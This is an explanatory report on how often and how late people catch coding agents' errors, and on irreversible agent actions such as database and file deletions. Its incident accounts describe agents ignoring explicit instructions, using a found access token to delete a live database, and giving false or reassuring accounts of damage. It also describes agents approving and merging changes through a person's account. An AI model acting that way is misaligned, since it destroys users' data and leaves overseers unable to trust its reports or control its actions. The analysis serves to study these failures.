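Staging holds an agent's changes for review, which helps only if the reviewer spots the errors. Records of real projects give some idea of how often and how late people find them. The rounding bug in the shop's invoices, for example, could come to light at four points. The programmer might try the page during the session and see a total that is a cent short, or question the changed line in the diff before committing it. A colleague might catch it when reviewing the pull request. Otherwise it enters the main version, and the shop finds out when a customer adds up an invoice by hand.

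### During the session

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of errors that surface while the agent is still working. It draws on logs that developers had made public, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes where the developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, quoting the messages as evidence. The model then checked its findings in a second pass and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93% to be genuine.

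Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven kinds. One episode can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages |
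| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Announced that an upload or test had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke the build |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to change code |
| Bungled a command | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

Developers can easily recognise the two most common kinds of error, because they know what they asked for. Faulty code, the kind tests expose best, accounts for less than a fifth of error episodes. Misreporting is a problem for people who check afterwards, since they often start checking when the agent reports that it has finished. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but violations of instructions and misreporting made up a growing share of them.

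In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust, and in another 8.44% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting git history and deleting uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project.

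The severity figures are uncertain. Tang and colleagues compared the model's severity labels with the experts' on 100 random episodes and found only 64% agreement. The experts had agreed with each other on 71% before settling their differences. At a rate of 11 in 16,118, a sample of 100 would probably contain no hard-to-reverse episodes, so the comparison gives almost no evidence of how well the model recognises them.

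The bigger limitation is that Tang and colleagues count only errors that the developer complained about in the chat. They miss errors that a developer quietly corrects by hand or never notices. The rounding bug would be missing from the data unless the programmer had spotted it. The 90.50% therefore describes errors that someone caught while the agent was still at hand, when most errors are easy to fix. Tang and colleagues think developers are absorbing the mistakes before they can spread, and don't take the figure as a sign that agents are safe.

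The same selection affects the figures on who fixes the errors. The logs show a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. An episode enters the data only if the developer objected, so most mistakes that an agent found and fixed on its own were excluded. The 2.99% therefore understates how often agents catch their own mistakes.

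Developers who worked with an agent inside their code editor had about 13 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 5 for those who used one from the command line. But damaging episodes with command-line agents more often affected something outside the project (7.8%, compared with 1.6% in editors). People tend to use command-line agents for longer, more independent work. Command-line users may complain less because there are fewer errors or because they see less of what the agent does, and the logs aren't enough to tell which.

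A related dataset suggests that people object mostly after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 18,000 sessions from about 700 public repositories, including many of those Tang and colleagues used. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after it had finished in about 46%. The second figure is far higher than the 5 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found at the command line, partly because it includes messages that only supply missing information. Estimates of how many errors people catch in a session therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as pushback.

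### Before the commit

The sessions in SWE-chat come from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions and links them to commits. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent made, marked which lines it had written, and checked which of those lines were committed. In this dataset, code "survives" if the user commits it, even if it is later changed or deleted.

Two rates measure how much of an agent's code programmers commit. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for the invoice page, replaces 20 of them itself, and the programmer commits 60 of the remaining 80. The "coding efficiency" is 60/100, or 60%, because it includes the lines the agent later replaced. The "code survival rate" leaves those lines out, so it is 60/80, or 75%. Across SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%.

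Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in the September release. Better agents or less demanding users could explain this rise, but the dataset also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, sessions more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Baumann and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes, so the rise is not evidence that any particular group of developers kept more of their agents' code.

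People left 29.8% of the agents' lines out of their commits, and agents rewrote another 8.1%, typically after the user had objected. Baumann and colleagues inspected 100 deletions to check that the omitted code was gone. In 92 cases the commit did not contain the code in any form, and in the other eight it contained something similar.

The records show that a line disappeared but not why, and the reason is not always an error. A programmer may ask for two designs of the invoice page and keep one, which discards half the lines even if both designs work. An agent may write a script to inspect data once, or add code that prints extra messages while it looks for a bug, and nobody would want to commit either. People also change their minds about what they want.

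A committed line can still be wrong. The rounding change, for example, would count as surviving code. Coding efficiency was 65.0% in sessions where an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and 55.9% in sessions where both the person and the agent contributed. Baumann and colleagues call the first group "vibe coding", whether or not the user read the code, and note that the higher rate may reflect better-targeted work or less scrutiny.

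Their security results give some reason to suspect that "vibe coding" commits got less scrutiny. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after each commit. Commits from vibe coding sessions introduced 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for mixed authorship and 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. A warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and people may delegate different kinds of software from the kinds they write themselves. But the people involved could have run such a program before committing, and they either didn't or accepted the code despite the warnings.

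SWE-chat also misses cases where a user abandons everything the agent did, because those session logs never reach the public repository. If another 20 lines were lost this way for every 100 in the dataset, the true efficiency would be 59.4/120, or 49.5%. Nobody knows how many such lines there are, but leaving them out must make the agents look more efficient than they were.

### At review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviews that take place. People were more likely to review human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, quote a figure of 61.4% for agent pull requests with no recorded human review. In some of these cases, the developer who started the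 agent may have read the diff before opening the pull request.

When people do review an agent's pull request, they usually start the same day. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured the time from opening to the first human review in GitHub data from December 2024 to July 2025. Median times were one to four hours for four agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code, whose pull requests were much larger. But only 5.4% of the pull requests from Codex, the most common agent, had any review records.

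Rejection rates are a poor measure of how many errors reviewers find. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones. Most rejections were due to the project's circumstances, such as someone else having already made the change. Projects were stricter with some kinds of agent work than others. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements.

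GitHub records who approved a change and for which version, so an approval looks like firmer evidence. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how far that record can be trusted when agents act through people's accounts. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that builds credit analysis software. The company was preparing for an audit of its security controls, and it required every change to its main version to pass a test run and be approved by an account other than the author's.

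From 3 October to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, apart from automatic dependency updates, met the rule. But Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions and found that in 71 of the merges (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, there were also signs that an agent had worked on the change, although GitHub showed it as one person's change approved by another person.

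Manji had decided to approve some of those 71 changes and had an agent pass on the decision, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which ones. It's also unclear how much human judgement went into the other 192. One of the two engineers who approved them told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve the change. A person who works this way can catch an agent's false alarms but may miss problems that the agent missed.

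On 1 October, before the rule was consistently enforced, a merge script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed the required test. Three had failed it, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had checked a summary status instead of the test itself, and GitHub's own enforcement was off during emergency security work. According to the transcripts, agent sessions made every change to the enforcement settings, using the same credentials that let them approve and merge.

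A problem could be merged even after a reviewer noticed it. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. In the earlier calculation, these problems would count as noticed but not repaired in time. Requesting changes instead of approving would have blocked the merge.

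Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, and that reading the diff alone added little. One had run a test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed in continuous integration. The invoice bug fits this account, since it showed only in the total. But these are two people at one company, and Manji is their manager.

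### After the merge

Once a change is in the main version, no routine step makes anyone look at it again, so researchers search the project's later history for signs that something was wrong. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one, and Kraishan looked for reverts. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed every line of source code that a pull request added until someone changed or deleted it. All three studies used AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and compared them with human ones, mostly from the first half of 2025.

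| Study | What it counted | Followed for | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that a later one fixed | 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests followed by an apparent revert | 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines that someone changed or deleted | At least 5 months | 28.0% | 34.5% |

Agents do worse than people in the first row and better in the last, while the result in the middle row depends on the agent. The results don't necessarily conflict, because each study counted something different.

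Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to counting errors. They found that 22.9% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by a merged bug fix to one of the same files. Because such fixes often repair something else, they used a language model, checked against human judges, to identify the ones that corrected the earlier change, which left 4.5% of the pull requests. In the period when the data covered both agents and people, the odds that an agent's change needed a fix were 1.62 times those for a person's change within the same repositories (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

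That could mean that agents make more errors, that people inspect agents' work more closely after the merge, or that people fix smaller faults because an agent can do it easily. The same agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, but a person may have noticed the error and told the agent to repair it.

Kraishan searched for commits within 90 days that touched a pull request's most-changed file and whose messages suggested a revert. This method misses errors corrected without mention of a revert, and it may include reverts of somebody else's change to the same file. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that projects also revert code because of a redesign. Codex's revert rate was about half the human rate, but the human pull requests came from only 810 repositories, and the agents together had at most 9,750 pull requests in those. At least 8,000 of the 17,756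 Codex pull requests in the comparison therefore came from other repositories, which may revert less.

Rahman and colleagues found that agents' code lasted slightly longer than people's. Their hazard ratio was 0.83, which means that at any given moment an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be changed than a human line in the same repository. The gap appeared only after the first two weeks. But people also change code to add features, and code can remain untouched because nobody has noticed its faults, so the rounding line might survive for years and improve the agents' average.

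### When the measurement decides the answer

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 repositories and found no significant difference in how long agents' and people's code lasted (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Popescu and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent they examined.

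In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. They listed nine choices researchers have to make, such as whether to count lines or pull requests and whether a reformatted line has "changed". They separated Devin, which developers can leave to work alone on a whole task, from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub's Copilot. They compared code from each group with human code, both across all repositories and within the same ones, and repeated each of these four comparisons with 22 combinations of the choices, 88 in total.

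Whether people seemed to change Devin's code sooner than human code depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories showed people changing Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than they would expect by chance. This adjustment matters because if one commit reformats 5,000 lines that Devin wrote in a single project, all those changes have the same cause and are little evidence about Devin's code in general.

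Comparisons within the same repositories showed no difference in how often Devin's code and human code were changed. But only 31 repositories contained both, so the analysis could detect only a difference of about threefold or more. It would probably miss a twofold difference in either direction.

The results for the more closely supervised agents varied less with the choice of method. Their code lasted longer than human code in 13 of the 22 comparisons across repositories and 11 of the 22 within them, and almost all the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

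Estimates of whether agents' code needs more bug fixes also depend on how researchers identify a fix. Many search commit messages for keywords, but a message beginning "fix:" may describe a change to the code's formatting. Rahman and colleagues had 618 commits labelled by hand and found that keyword rules matched those labels poorly, while language models matched them about as well as two people matched each other. After correcting for the models' mistakes, they estimated that bug fixes made up about 24% of the changes to agents' code and about the same share of the changes to human code. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, whether they found more corrective work for agents depended on which classifier they used.

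The field evidence doesn't show that agents' merged code is generally worse or better than people's. The higher rate of verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found is the best sign of a problem, because they checked each fix against the change it was meant to correct. But Rahman and colleagues repeated five published analyses, including that one, and found that a single change of method could alter the main result of each.

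### How long errors stay hidden

These studies give rough times for errors that someone found. In SWE-chat, half of Claude Code's turns end within about 20 seconds, so a user who is watching can object within minutes of a mistake. Reviewers usually begin within hours. Of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found in the 30 days after a merge, half arrived in the first week. Rahman and colleagues found that when people changed lines written by agents or humans, they typically did so after about 40 days, but most of those changes weren't bug fixes.

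Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, but this figure leaves out later fixes. If just as many came after day 30, only a quarter of all fixes came in the first week. The researchers also measured the time until an error was fixed, not until it was discovered, so these figures aren't true detection delays. If a customer complains about an invoice on Monday and the fix goes in on Friday, the project's history records only the Friday fix.

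Recent code can look better because its faults haven't surfaced yet. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs. The share of agent pull requests that had introduced a bug fell over time, and mostly did not differ significantly from the human share. Better agents may explain the decline, but unless every change had the same amount of time in use, there was less time to find bugs in the later ones.

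Some faults remain in a project even when a program could detect them immediately. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues used automatic code checkers to find problems that AI-written commits had introduced, then looked for the same problems in each project's latest version. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 22.7% were still there. Some of these may be too minor to fix. People may not have noticed all of the other 77.3%, because a problem can also disappear when someone rewrites the code for another reason.

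No study has followed the same errors from the session through the months after the merge. Tang and colleagues counted complaints, Baumann and colleagues counted lines, and Manji counted approvals, so their percentages can't be combined into an overall rate. None of them could count the errors that nobody found, so no one can calculate from these records what share of an agent's errors people notice in time, the middle and most important factor in the earlier calculation.

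The evidence is also partly out of date, because most of the code in the studies of merged changes dates from the first half of 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. Nearly all the projects are public. In a private company, colleagues may report an error in conversation and fix it in an unrelated commit, which would leave even less for a researcher to find.

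## Actions that cannot be taken back

Discovering an error late does little harm if the old state can still be restored. The shop's programmer can correct the rounding bug months after the merge and reissue a few invoices. But some actions are irreversible, meaning the user has no acceptable way to undo their effects. Noticing an error in one of these within a minute may be no better than noticing it after a month. Irreversible actions are surprisingly hard to identify in advance.

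### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them:

| Class | What it means | Examples | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, fetching a web page | None |
| Reversible | Another action cancels it exactly | Creating a file, switching a setting on | Usually small |
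| Compensable | Nothing cancels it exactly, but a further action leaves an acceptable result | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Never zero |
| Irreversible | No further action helps, or it would cost too much | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data | Full correction is impossible |

Compensable actions are those that need a compensating action, an idea that Zhai and colleagues take from the saga pattern in databases. They developed the classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose the shop's agent has read the price list, emailed an offer to a customer and started on a delivery plan when the owner decides to raise prices. Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, which is the email. It goes back to just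 before the email, cancels or compensates for everything it did from there on, and continues with the new prices.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule with the DeepSeek-V3 model on simulated tasks such as planning an event. In each task, a new request contradicted an action that the agent could compensate for but not undo, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule scored 3.07 on average. Agents that undid everything and started again scored 3.17, a difference that could be chance, but they discarded 11.41 steps per run, compared with 0.78 for agents that followed the rule. Agents that had the final request from the start scored 3.79. Following the rule therefore left a worse result than never having taken the contradicted action, although some of the gap may come from the longer and messier run. The gap would probably be wider with real tools, because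 a real customer might already have ordered at the old price, which can't happen in the simulation.

The table makes the classes look tidier than they are. In computing, an operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Zhai and colleagues use that as their formula, but it also fits deleting a folder, since deleting it again changes nothing. They clearly mean read-only actions, and even those can do harm. When an agent that runs on a cloud model opens the shop's `.env` file, it sends the passwords to the model provider's servers, and they may later turn up in a log or a commit.

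### The same action under different circumstances

Zhai and colleagues assign a class to each tool before the run starts. This can't be done reliably for many actions, because the right class depends on who holds a copy and how much time has passed.

Suppose the agent pushes the shop's `.env` file, which contains the password for the payment service, to a public repository. The programmer can replace the password within minutes, and the old one stops working. This compensating action prevents further use of the leaked password, but if a stranger has already used it to download the customers' names and addresses, no later step can get them back. The programmer may not even know whether this happened unless the payment service keeps a record of logins.

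Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send", and cancelling it then undoes the action completely because nobody outside has seen it. After that, the sender can only follow up with a correction. This is usually good enough for a wrong price, but if the agent attached the customer list by mistake, a second email asking the recipient to delete it does little to undo the disclosure.

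A refund is the textbook example of a compensating action, yet Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible. How easily a mistaken payment can be corrected depends on who has the money. If the agent charges a customer's card twice, the shop holds the extra payment and can return it, perhaps losing a processing fee. If the agent pays a supplier's bill into the wrong account, the shop has to ask a stranger to give the money back. A transfer scheduled for the next morning has not settled, so the shop can still cancel it.

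How much of a deleted database can be recovered depends almost entirely on preparation. Suppose the shop copies its database to another company's servers at 3:00 every night, the agent deletes the original at 16:00, and customers place 20 orders an hour from 9:00. The shop loses 140 orders and can rebuild some of them from payment records. Without the separate copy, it loses everything. Backups stored with the original may be deleted along with it. Railway, which hosts programs and databases, says in its documentation that wiping a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files, also deletes the volume's backups. Restoring a backup on Railway also removes all the newer ones, so a customer who hastily restores an old backup can't then switch to a more recent one.

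Git normally refuses a push that would remove other people's commits, but a forced push overrides this and replaces the shared history on the server with the agent's copy. The removed commits are easy to restore on the same day, but this gets harder as other copies of them disappear. Suppose a colleague pushes two commits at noon and the agent, working from a copy made that morning, force-pushes at one o'clock. The two commits vanish from the shared branch, but the colleague still has them on a laptop and can push them again. A month later, the colleague may have a new laptop with a fresh download of the project, which lacks both commits. Recovery then depends on what the server has kept.

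### One delete command at Railway

The way a system is set up can determine whether a deletion can be undone. Until late April 2026, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made with `volumeDelete`, a command that programs send to Railway directly, took effect at once.

On 13 April, a Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the command to settle a conflict between two volumes and had deleted the one with the company's live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The customer did not mention an agent.

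Eleven days later an agent sent the same command at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. It searched for another way in, found an access token (a long password for programs) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the live database, all in nine seconds.

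PocketOS had several safety nets, and all of those within Crane's reach failed:

- The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As the agent later quoted them, the rules gave forced pushes and hard resets as examples, both of which a programmer can often repair. The agent ignored the general point and deleted a volume.
- Crane had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, but it allowed every operation on the account. Crane blames Railway for offering no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing for Railway, answers that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious.
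- The 48-hour window didn't apply, because the deletion came through the command and not the website.
- The volume's backups disappeared along with it, and the newest separate copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane restored that old copy. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

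On Sunday Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. The chief executive confirmed this in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the website, but Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre fire, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

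The deletion was reversible, but for two days Crane could not reverse it. During that time it met the definition of an irreversible action, since no step available to the user could remove its effect. The restore also didn't undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday. Crane's post had drawn millions of readers, which may have helped get the data restored. The customer who had run the same command on 13 April got a polite refusal, and an automatic message later closed the thread. If Railway kept off-site copies of every customer's volume, as Abdelwahab writes, that customer's data may have been recoverable too.

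Railway then changed the command so that a volume deleted this way stays recoverable for 48 hours, as on the website (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). An agent could send the same command today, and the customer could undo the deletion without help. But 48 hours is short. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so under the new rule the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once because the product stopped working, but a company that uses its database only on weekdays might not notice the loss until Monday morning, after the window had closed.

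The new window also covers only one way of losing data. Soon after the PocketOS recovery, another customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway for help after a database command had removed all the tables of a children's education business. The customer cited the PocketOS case and asked for the same rescue. The reply was that Railway protects against the loss of a volume, but this volume was intact and the command had run as written. Railway had nothing to roll back to because the customer had not set up backups. The customer had saved the database's raw files before restarting anything, and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

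### Forty-eight thousand files through a link

On Windows, a junction is a folder that points to another folder, so opening it shows the other folder's contents. A program that deletes everything in a folder without recognising a junction inside it also deletes the files in the folder the junction points to.

In September 2026 a developer reported that a cleanup script written by Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files of a Windows project in 103 seconds and damaged the project's local git data, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the way the script handled junctions. The news coverage rests on this one developer's account, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* writes that the agent "allegedly" deleted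 the files.

If the report is accurate, the user found out quickly because the agent itself announced, "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline. This helped little because the version history was on the same disk as the files, where the same script could reach it. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, stresses that the deletion took the data that could have helped with a rollback. Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover scripts run in the shell. Watching live could not have saved much either, since the script was removing about 470 files a second. Commits already pushed to a server would have been out of the script's reach.

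### When an agent describes the damage as permanent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's posts on X during the project, the agent told him that Replit's rollback couldn't restore a database and that the data was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

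The statement about rollback was wrong, and apparently only a guess about how Replit's product worked. The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, it called the deletion the "most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed it two days later. A model writes such explanations afterwards, in answer to a question. They aren't a record of what the command did, still less of what the hosting company has in storage.

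A user who believes an agent's false claim that data is lost may start rebuilding in the same place and overwrite what a restore would have needed. Agents also give false reassurance. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, and another made up steps for recovering the data.

### Damage outside programming

Personal files often have less protection than code, because few people keep version history for their photographs. Early in 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to tidy a family computer, and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, which sells container software and so has an interest in such stories, the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which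 don't move files to the Trash. Davidov reportedly recovered the photos through iCloud, Apple's online storage, which keeps deleted files for 30 days. After that, the deletion would have been permanent.

Whether deleted files can be recovered can depend on how they were deleted. The forum post *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes a Cursor agent that was asked to delete one folder of an image-generation program. Misplaced quotation marks made the command delete from the top of the drive instead, and the user lost games and other files. The command `rmdir /s /q` skips the Recycle Bin, where a folder deleted with the mouse normally goes.

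Several of these incidents began with tidying up. The CyberSec Guru describes how a project in Bengaluru that makes 3D records of historical inscriptions lost data after a quoting error in a command meant to clear a cache. Docker recounts how Claude Code tried to remove a folder named `~` that it had created by mistake. In the shell, an unquoted `~` means the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook the home folder for a temporary copy and wiped it while trying to undo its own error. Most users want agents to clean up after themselves, but a single wrong character matters most in commands that delete files.

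### What 290 public reports add

Single incidents make the news because they are dramatic, so a larger collection is useful. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 in GitHub issues, 31 on social media, 25 in product forums, 18 in blog posts and 11 in the United States' public database of software vulnerabilities. They counted each incident once and left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

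Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, 49 were demonstrations that an attack would work, and 83 described a weakness without showing any effect. Zhong and colleagues calculated their figures on consequences from the 207 incidents and demonstrations, leaving out reports that lacked the relevant detail, so each row below has a different, smaller total. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

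| Question | Answer in the reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do to the files? | Overwrote or otherwise changed them 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% (system files 15%, the user's own files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
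| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Not fully 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% |

The 40% includes 23% who lost everything affected and 17% who lost part of it, such as work they hadn't yet committed to git. The easy recoveries often took a single git command. Auto-approve contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. In 31 reports, the user approved a command whose effect the prompt didn't show, so asking for approval didn't always help.

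In these reports people noticed the damage quickly but often couldn't repair it. By contrast, a programmer can repair the rounding bug in the shop's invoices in a minute but may never notice it. In the earlier calculation, the weak factor is noticing for faulty code and restoring for lost files.

Figures from user reports don't represent file damage in general, because people choose what to report. Someone who loses a thesis is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file with one command. As a made-up example, suppose agents damage files 10,000 times, and in 100 of those cases the user can't recover the file. If 20 of those 100 users post about it and 30 of the other 9,900 do, 40% of the 50 reports describe unrecoverable damage, although the true share is 1%.

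The 83% has a similar weakness, because people can only report damage they have noticed. The reports in which the user never noticed came from security researchers and typically described password theft. File damage that neither users nor researchers have found is missing, so the real share of incidents that people notice at once is probably lower. Most of the reports come from GitHub, so they also over-represent tools whose makers collect complaints there.

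### Three rates that don't measure the same thing

Three published figures seem to measure how often agents take irreversible actions, and they range from less than 0.1% to 40%.

| Figure | Share of what | How the researchers got it | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Anthropic) | All tool calls, right or wrong | A model judged each call from its context | Backups, undo windows, and whether the action was real |
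| 0.07%, or 11 of 16,118 (Tang and colleagues) | Errors that developers complained about while working | A model judged the damage from session logs | Errors that nobody noticed during the session |
| 40% (Zhong and colleagues) | Publicly reported file damage with a known outcome | Researchers and an agent labelled the reports | Damage that nobody thought worth posting |

Anthropic had its model judge 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) that customers' agents had made through its programming interface. About 8,000 appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most such emails are presumably correct and don't need to be undone. Tang and colleagues looked at errors instead, in coding sessions where any damage was usually easy to repair. Zhong and colleagues looked at damage bad enough for someone to write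 about. The share of irreversible cases was lowest in Anthropic's random sample, higher among the errors and highest among the reported damage.

The 0.8% figure is also uncertain. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the actions had real effects, and believes that many of the most alarming ones were security tests. Its sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as programming agents that repeatedly edit files, which probably lowers the figure. A model given only the call also has no information about its context. The `volumeDelete` command would have looked the same in March 2026, when the customer couldn't undo it, and in May, when the customer could.

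If 0.8% of tool calls are in fact irreversible, a run of 300 calls would contain an average of 2.4 irreversible ones (300 × 0.008). If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, about 91% of such runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.992³⁰⁰).

Irreversible calls aren't spread evenly across runs. An agent that fixes an invoice page reads files, edits them and runs tests, and may do nothing irreversible all day. An agent that answers customers sends emails constantly. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, 100 runs of 300 calls each contain 240 of them. If 96 of those runs only change code and the other four send 60 emails each, the average is still 2.4 irreversible calls per run, but only 4% of the runs contain any. Anthropic's data can't show whether real use is closer to this example or to an even spread, because it covers single calls that Anthropic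 had no reliable way to group into sessions.

Zhai and colleagues run into the same problem when they predict the cost of a task from its tools. They define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the shop's agent has eight tools, and all but the email and payment tools qualify, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. They conclude that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − 0.75) × *n* actions with an unavoidable cost of going back, which is 75 for a run of 300. This would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but a programming agent with an email tool may never use it.

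When irreversible calls are concentrated in a few runs, so are the irreversible mistakes. If one email in a hundred is wrong, each of the four mailing runs has about a 45% chance of sending at least one wrong email (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), while the 96 programming runs send none. The 45% figure holds only if the errors are independent, but if the agent fills in one faulty template, all 60 customers in that run get the wrong price.

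## Checking beforehand only what cannot be undone

If someone had read the first of the 60 emails before the other 59 went out, they could have caught the wrong price in under a minute. Approving the agent's file edits one by one is much less useful, because git can restore the files. This suggests letting the agent carry out reversible actions without asking, and having a person or program check the rest before they run.

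### When a check is worth its cost

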